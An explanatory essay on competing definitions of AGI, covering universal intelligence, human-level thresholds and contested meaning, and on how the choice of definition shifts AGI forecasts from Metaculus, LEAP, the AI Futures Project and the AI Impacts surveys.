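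The chess example proves less than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. Carlsen's losses to software show that people reach a fairly low level at chess, not that human ability is narrow. People didn't evolve to play chess, but they can learn it, along with tax law and the violin. The vast number of problems that people can't learn to solve at all is better evidence that human ability is narrow.

A definition can use people as a measure without claiming that they are fully general, just as engineers rate engines in horsepower without claiming that horses are the most powerful things possible. Goldfeder and colleagues call it inconsistent to use the word "general" for a human standard, but this is mainly an objection to the name. They answer that names matter because they set a field's goals, and that a field trying to copy people may neglect useful abilities that people lack. That is a fair warning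 to researchers, but a contract or forecast can still use a human threshold.

### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) sets an older standard that does not refer to people. It defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an environment is anything an agent can act in and receive rewards from. In one example, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The best guess with fair coins is always one, but a good agent will notice if the coins are biased and change its guess.

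Their formula adds up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward in each can't exceed 1:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment and *E* is the set of all such environments. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K* is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.

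Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about a millionth. Some weighting is necessary because an infinite number of environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. For example, most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

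Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one fairly complex environment with a small weight. A basic program that records which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best one scores higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those may run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether they will eventually stop and give the right output. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) accept that the measure is "only a theoretical definition" and look for a version that could test real agents.

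An approximation still depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Changing the language changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages, but 20 extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of weights matters. They describe an environment in which one first move brings full reward forever and another brings none, and they choose the weights so that this environment counts for 99.9 percent of the total. An agent's first move there determines whether it scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever else it can do.

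Leike and Hutter also show that, in some languages, an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when its design and the test use the same language, can score close to the minimum when they use different ones. Leike and Hutter call the languages behind such results unnatural, but report that the search for a natural one has failed so far. Universal intelligence is therefore relative in the way Majumdar describes, except that someone has to choose a language instead of a list of tasks.

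The weighting also makes the measure a poor guide to practical ability. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although nearly all environments are more complex. As plain text, 100 bits is about 12 letters, so a task as complex as running a hospital would hardly affect the score.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

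Goldfeder and colleagues reject universal intelligence as infeasible because no agent with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. This is a weak objection to using it as a scale, since a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. A system has this intelligence if it can learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system learns, which is close to Chollet's efficiency measure, except that they don't want to use human performance as the benchmark.

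They expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, and think different AIs should fold proteins and fold laundry. With limited resources, a system that learns both tasks will probably do each less well than a specialist. They allow an exception for a broad model with specialized parts, which makes the prediction hard to test, because they could credit those parts if a broad model matched the specialists.

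Goldfeder and colleagues say that a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. Their own is hard to assess because they leave the debate over what counts as "useful" to others and give no unit for speed. An AI that learned a board game in one afternoon by playing 40 million games would be fast if speed were measured in hours but slow if it were measured in games played. Their definition also still depends on human baselines, because showing that a system can outperform people at everything they do requires knowing how well people do it, so the proposal is in part a much higher human-level threshold.

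### Who gains from a vague term

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. Competent people argue endlessly about what counts as art because calling something art is partly a judgment of its value. Aguilera Briones argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that AGI partly fits this description. If so, better evidence about what AI systems can do will not by itself end the dispute over what counts as AGI.

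Whoever sets the definition of AGI decides when a company can announce that it has arrived, which can raise the company's value or trigger regulation. Aguilera Briones points out that a company can suggest to investors that AGI is close and to regulators that it is far away. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI is "not a super useful term" because companies and individuals define it differently, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI or human level AI is not a super useful term* (2025). At the time, OpenAI was raising money on the promise of building AGI.

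A company can gain from a vague definition without having caused the vagueness. Altman's explanation is true whatever his motives, and academics with no shares in an AI company also disagree about the definition. Vagueness can also be a disadvantage, which may be one reason Microsoft and OpenAI stopped tying payments to AGI. Aguilera Briones agrees that having a stake in a definition doesn't make it false.

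A contested term can still get a working definition. Astronomers disagreed about whether Pluto was a planet, and more observations could not settle what "planet" should mean. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted to adopt a definition. Some astronomers still dislike it, but it is clear that Pluto does not meet it.

### A procedure for judging AGI claims

Aguilera Briones proposed a procedure in June 2026 for judging definitions of AGI instead of AI systems. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

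| Definition | Can be tested | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better than people at most mental tasks" | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
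| Chollet and ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change it. The procedure doesn't combine these findings into a total, because a technically strong definition might still leave all the decisions to one company.

Aguilera Briones applied the procedure to the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim could succeed under the first definition in the table if people accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. It failed under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires a system to match the adult on every ability, including memory. The claim takes its comparison with a well-educated adult from that definition but omits the rest of the standard.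 Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can settle the claim until its supporters name the tasks and the rules.

The evidence in this trial came from 2024 and 2025, so some of it, such as the low ARC-AGI-2 scores, is out of date. One person made the ratings, and nobody has tested whether independent raters would agree. Another rater might rate Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of comparison only "partial", because they never tested a group of well-educated adults on the full set of tasks.

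Aguilera Briones is especially concerned about countries that adopt definitions written elsewhere. The 19 countries in one Latin American index produce about 6.6 percent of world output but receive about 1.12 percent of global AI investment, and they have little influence over the benchmarks that other countries treat as standard. Aguilera Briones proposes that these countries build the capacity to challenge an imported definition, do their own certification and refuse later changes. Aguilera Briones discloses that wider adoption of these ideas would help the author's career, the kind of interest the audit is meant to record.

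### More than one usable standard

The arguments about relativity and contested meaning both show that AGI has no uniquely correct definition, but a practical standard doesn't have to be unique. For example, the alcohol limit for drivers is lower in much of Europe than in most US states, and police can enforce both limits. Several definitions of AGI can likewise coexist if people say which one they are using.

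The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive. Someone leaving Chicago knows to head west and can wait until they arrive to decide whether Santa Cruz is part of the Bay Area. By this reasoning, people could prepare for AGI for years without agreeing on a threshold.

In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses a similar picture to reach the opposite conclusion. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" that was useful to point at from a distance. She argues that the word now misleads people because the best systems are inside the cloud, where they meet some definitions and fall well short of others. If AI had improved evenly, one system might have met most of the definitions at about the same time, but progress has been jagged, so systems meet them at different times.

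Toner and Irving disagree less than they seem to, because Irving's comparison also implies that borders matter once the driver is close. The split verdicts on GPT-6 Astra suggest that AI is now close enough to AGI for the exact definition to matter.

The May 2025 AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that a company's declaration of AGI "is not an actionable event", whatever definition the company uses. That claim was too strong while Microsoft's contract with OpenAI still depended on such a declaration, but it is closer to true now.

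Toner would replace the term with specific milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research, AI that could survive without people to supply its energy and chips, or AI that is as adaptable as a person. These milestones are more informative because each one suggests a reason to care, but they still need thresholds. To recognize AI that is as adaptable as a person, for example, someone would have to decide which people to compare it with, what both should learn and how quickly.

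## How the choice of definition moves forecasts

Any date for AGI depends on which threshold the forecaster has in mind. Forecasts from 2026 put AGI, or something close to it, anywhere from 2027 to 2050, and an earlier survey question gave a date of 2116. The dates vary partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because they are predicting different events under the same name.

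### Two dates from one website

The two Metaculus questions from 2020 allow a fairly clean comparison, because they are on the same website and many of the same people probably answer both. In June 2026 their median forecasts were nearly five years apart, and both moved earlier over the following weeks. The ranges in brackets cover the middle half of the combined forecast.

| Question | June 2026 | Late July 2026 |
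|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | June 2028 (Nov 2026 to Mar 2032) | September 2027 (Sept 2026 to Nov 2029) |
| General AI | February 2033 (Mar 2029 to June 2041) | November 2030 (Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) |
| Gap between the medians | 4 years 8 months | 3 years 2 months |

By late July, the harder list of tests added about three years to the date on Metaculus, compared with almost five in June. The forum post *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* gives the site's median in February as 2033, so the date for general AI hardly changed for four months and then moved more than two years earlier in less than two months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after the June and July medians, so the medians may well have moved again.

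### Other events that forecasters call AGI

Other forecasters define AGI by work or expertise rather than by four tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on LEAP, a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events).

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes dates for several milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines one of them, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines two more. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's description and predicted date.

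| Forecast | What has to happen | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | A commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | *Automated coder*: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 |
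| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | *Superhuman AI researcher*: a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | *Top-expert-dominating AI*: AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | *Powerful AI*: AI matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |

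LEAP's median year for AGI, 2050, assumes that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Panelists had first estimated the chance of this happening, and the median expert said 80 percent. The 2050 figure is therefore not a prediction that AGI will probably exist by then.

Someone who held both of these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 percent. On the same assumption, the experts' median forecast was a 75 percent chance by 2065, so the overall chance would pass 50 percent around 2057. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

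A footnote in the same article describes AGI differently, as a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition requires more skill than beating nine out of ten professionals, and it leaves out the cost limit.

An automated coder is a much narrower achievement than the others in the table, since it could write all of a company's software and be useless at law or nursing. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that the AI Futures Project uses "AGI" in its charts to mean top-expert-dominating AI. They also say that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so someone who shared all their technical views but expected governments to slow AI down would give a later date.

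This group and the LEAP experts disagree about the speed of progress, and their definitions can't explain the gap between their forecasts. Beating the top experts at virtually everything is harder than beating the 90th-percentile professional at 90 percent of tasks, yet the AI Futures Project gives it a substantial chance of happening before 2028. The LEAP definition has a cost limit and the other doesn't, and the LEAP survey took place half a year earlier, but neither difference comes close to explaining a gap of two decades.

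Redwood Research turned Anthropic's description of powerful AI into checkable criteria. Such an AI should be able to do virtually all AI research by itself, virtually all the remote research work at most companies in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed.

In late 2025 Redwood Research gave powerful AI a 6 percent chance of arriving by early 2027, mainly because progress would have to run far ahead of existing trends, such as METR's time horizons for software tasks. The METR trend implied that AI would complete three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by early May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Progress has therefore run ahead of the trend, which makes 6 percent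 look low, though completing three-hour tasks is still far from automating all AI research.

### One survey and two dates 69 years apart

Researchers can measure how much a definition matters by dividing similar people at random and asking each group a different version of the question. Comparing the forecasts of existing groups can't show this, because those groups also differ in their beliefs about AI. The research project AI Impacts randomly assigned versions of the question in its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in 2025 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

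One group estimated when unaided machines would outperform people at every task (*high-level machine intelligence* in the survey), and another estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable (*full automation of labor*).

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

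An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later.

The survey asked when occupations would become automatable, not when employers would automate them. For the question about tasks, AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as ability. Employers can take decades to adopt a machine that already works, so this would explain a long delay if the survey had asked about adoption.

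A more likely cause is that the two words bring different things to mind. "Every task" suggests a long list of separate exercises, like those in AI benchmarks, while "every occupation" suggests a surgeon or a primary-school teacher, with all the judgment and responsibility the job involves. The researchers who got the occupations version had also just answered questions about particular jobs, which may have drawn their attention to the hardest ones. Only the tasks version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so a few respondents to the occupations version may have allowed for a war or a collapse.

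The way AI Impacts calculated the dates adds further uncertainty. Half of the people who got the tasks question gave the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the 1,714 curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. Sarma and colleagues say the choice between asking for years and asking for chances can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

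A date more than 90 years away, such as 2116, also depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curves. The two groups' 10 percent dates are only a decade apart, so the groups disagree much less about the years that researchers can say most about.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyzes the answers and combines the two questions into one forecast, with a 20 percent chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. One group's curve was at 50 percent by 2047 and the other's had passed 10 percent, so an equal average would be at least 30 percent. The reanalysis must therefore also have combined individual answers differently, so the statistical method changed the forecast as well as the wording.

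### Threshold, speed and private definitions

Suppose that in January 2027 two friends, Ana and Ben, agree on when AI will reach each of five milestones.

| Milestone | Year on which Ana and Ben agree |
|---|---|
| Beats most professionals at short, self-contained office tasks | 2028 |
| Runs a large software project for months without supervision | 2030 |
| Does nearly every remote job as well as an experienced worker | 2032 |
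| Does those jobs for less than the worker's pay | 2034 |
| Cooks, cleans and does repairs in unfamiliar homes | 2038 |

Ana thinks the first milestone is enough for AGI, so she says 2028. Ben thinks a general intelligence must be able to cope with the physical world, so he says 2038. Their dates differ by ten years even though they expect the same events.

Their friend Chloe also says 2038. Her definition of AGI is the third milestone, nearly every remote job, but she expects progress to take a little more than twice as long as the other two expect. Her date matches Ben's even though she disagrees with him about every row of the table. Ben expects remote jobs to go in 2032, and if he plans to retrain as an electrician then, Chloe will tell him he has another six years.

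Different thresholds also produce a smaller gap between forecast dates when people expect faster progress. If Ana and Ben both expected everything to take half as long, their AGI dates would be five years apart instead of ten. This may partly explain why the gap between the two Metaculus medians narrowed as both moved earlier.

The AI Futures Project's simplest model makes it possible to compare the effects of threshold and speed in a real forecast. The model uses *coding uplift*, the number of times faster that software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

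$$\text{months to automated coder} = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)$$

Here *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift at which AI counts as an automated coder, and *d* is the doubling time in months. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for *u*, 20 for *U* and five months for *d*. These put an automated coder about 21 months away, in roughly May 2028.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months to automated coder |
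|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32, not 20 | 25 |
| Doubling takes ten months, not five | 42 |
| Today's uplift is 1.04, not 2 | 44 |

The threshold of 32 comes from the group's full model, and 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound for today's uplift, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Raising the threshold by more than half adds less than four months, while the other two changes each double the wait. In this forecast, disagreements about speed and AI's current usefulness matter far more than the exact threshold. Moving from "writes all the software" to "beats experts at everything" could matter much more.

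New evidence about the speed of AI progress can also change a forecast quickly. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, with the definition unchanged, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They changed their forecasts mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with AI itself responsible for most of the increase. In December 2025, by contrast, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than an earlier model had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then.

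Forecasters may keep the same definition but change their minds about what satisfies it. In early 2026 Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need to complete three-year software tasks 80 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 then impressed him enough to lower this to one year. With the four-month doubling time he estimated then, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

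It is also often unclear whether forecasters are answering the written question or using their own idea of AGI. On Metaculus, 357 people have estimated how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI, with a median of 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the forecast date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. A superintelligent system could presumably work out how to direct a robot that assembles a model car, so the crowd seems to expect the greater achievement first.

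The mismatch could arise without any mistake by forecasters. Medians from different questions can't strictly be added together, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. Even a superintelligence wouldn't settle Barnett's question until somebody had it build the car or its developers credibly stated that it met the criteria. But some forecasters probably read "general AI" in the title and give a date for that, without thinking much about the car requirement.

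LEAP's AGI question has the opposite problem, because it explicitly asks about other people's opinions. A panelist who expects a qualifying system in 2040 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2045. A commenter on the forum post *Introducing LEAP* made a related objection to an earlier question, which asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for AI progress. Someone may be confident that 30 percent of the panel will choose the fastest scenario without thinking that scenario has a 30 percent chance of being right.

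### Why undefined forecasts cannot be scored

The *Brier score*, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Suppose someone said in 2024 that there was an 80 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2026. If AGI now exists, the forecast scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, which is excellent. If it doesn't, the forecast scores (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, which is much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent would get.

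GPT-6 Astra meets some definitions of AGI and fails others. The scorecard lists Elon Musk as expecting AGI by the end of 2026. Without a definition, his supporters could soon call that forecast correct and his critics could call it wrong. Both positions would be defensible even if the two sides agreed on what AI can do, so nobody would learn whether to trust his next forecast.

Vague probabilities cause the same trouble. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's "we expect" sounds like a chance above 50 percent, while elsewhere the company says only that powerful AI "could" arrive on that schedule. If it doesn't arrive by then, a forecaster who gave it 90 percent was badly wrong, but one who gave it 30 percent may have been quite reasonable.

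A central date can also be the *mode*, the most likely year, or the *median*, the year by which AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a story in which AI surpasses people in 2027. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median will usually fall after the mode if AI development can face long delays but can't go much faster than a certain pace. Critics who treated 2027 as the year by which the group thought AGI would probably exist therefore misread the forecast.

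Readers could still check the scenario because it contained many specific numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared those numbers with what had happened and found that progress was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75 percent with more data. They were grading their own work, but outsiders can repeat the comparison.

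### Named levels

One remedy is to replace the single term with several levels of ability, each with its own name and test. If Ana then forecast "level 1" and Ben "level 4", they would see that they were predicting different things. A forecaster who thinks AGI will never exist because no machine can be truly intelligent could still predict when a machine will pass each test.

Naming levels of AGI helps forecasters only if each level has a test. Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" has no agreed list of tasks, so two people who forecast it may still disagree about whether it has arrived. The AI Futures Project's milestones depend on what a company *would* prefer to do, and no company is likely to test that preference by firing its engineers. Insiders could make a good guess, but outsiders would mostly have to trust it.

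New terms also tend to join the old ones instead of replacing them. Even the AI Futures Project, which has three carefully separated terms, went back to "AGI" when it plotted how its views had changed since 2021.

### Forecasts of separate capabilities

Forecasters can also predict particular results instead of AGI, such as a score on a mathematics test. These forecasts are easy to check, often within months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many of them with the results. He had joined LEAP in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic.

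The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 survey in which, according to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem around 2054. AI produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. This gives good reason to suspect that the 2023 survey's dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor are also too late, although proving theorems is closer to what current AI does best than physical work such as plumbing.

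Separate forecasts also reveal assumptions that a single AGI date hides. The median LEAP expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2030, but didn't expect AGI until 2050. These experts evidently think much will remain to be done after AI can handle a full day's programming. Someone who thinks little will remain can now dispute that assumption directly.

However, skill at predicting benchmarks may not show whose AGI date to believe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. If both groups expect similar scores in the next year, they must disagree about something else, such as whether high scores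 lead to useful work or how much AI will speed up its own development. Forecasts of those things would distinguish the two groups better than forecasts of scores on another mathematics test.

### Converting between definitions

The remaining option is to translate existing forecasts into a common definition. FutureSearch tried this with several well-known forecasters, using the definition "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". It admitted that this was "a bit of a stretch" for some of them, but included everyone whose definition seemed close enough. This works for tracking whether each person's forecast is moving earlier or later. It is less reliable for comparing forecasters, because a three-year gap between two people's forecasts might come entirely from their different definitions.

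Adding a fixed number of years to a forecast for one definition soon stops giving an accurate forecast for another, because the gap between them changes. In June 2026 a reader of Metaculus might have concluded that general AI comes four years and eight months after weakly general AI. Adding that gap to the late July date for weakly general AI gives the spring of 2032 for general AI, about a year and a half later than the actual median. In the AI Impacts surveys, the gap between the forecasts for every task and every occupation fell from 104 years in 2022 to 69 years in 2023.

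Skipping the conversion is worse. According to the scorecard, expert medians fell from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. The first date matches the 2022 AI Impacts survey's forecast for every task, and the second matches the Metaculus forecast for a system that passes Barnett's four tests. If those are the sources, the scorecard compares AI researchers' answers to one question with forecasting-website members' answers to another. Within the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

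Forecasts could be converted from one definition to another more reliably if the same forecasters answered questions that differed in only one respect. LEAP could ask its panel for one date under its current definition, one without the cost limit and one with physical work included. Each person's answers would show how many years they think the cost limit or physical work adds. Forecasters would probably also notice when their answers contradicted each other, for example if they expected machines to do every task decades before machines could do every job.
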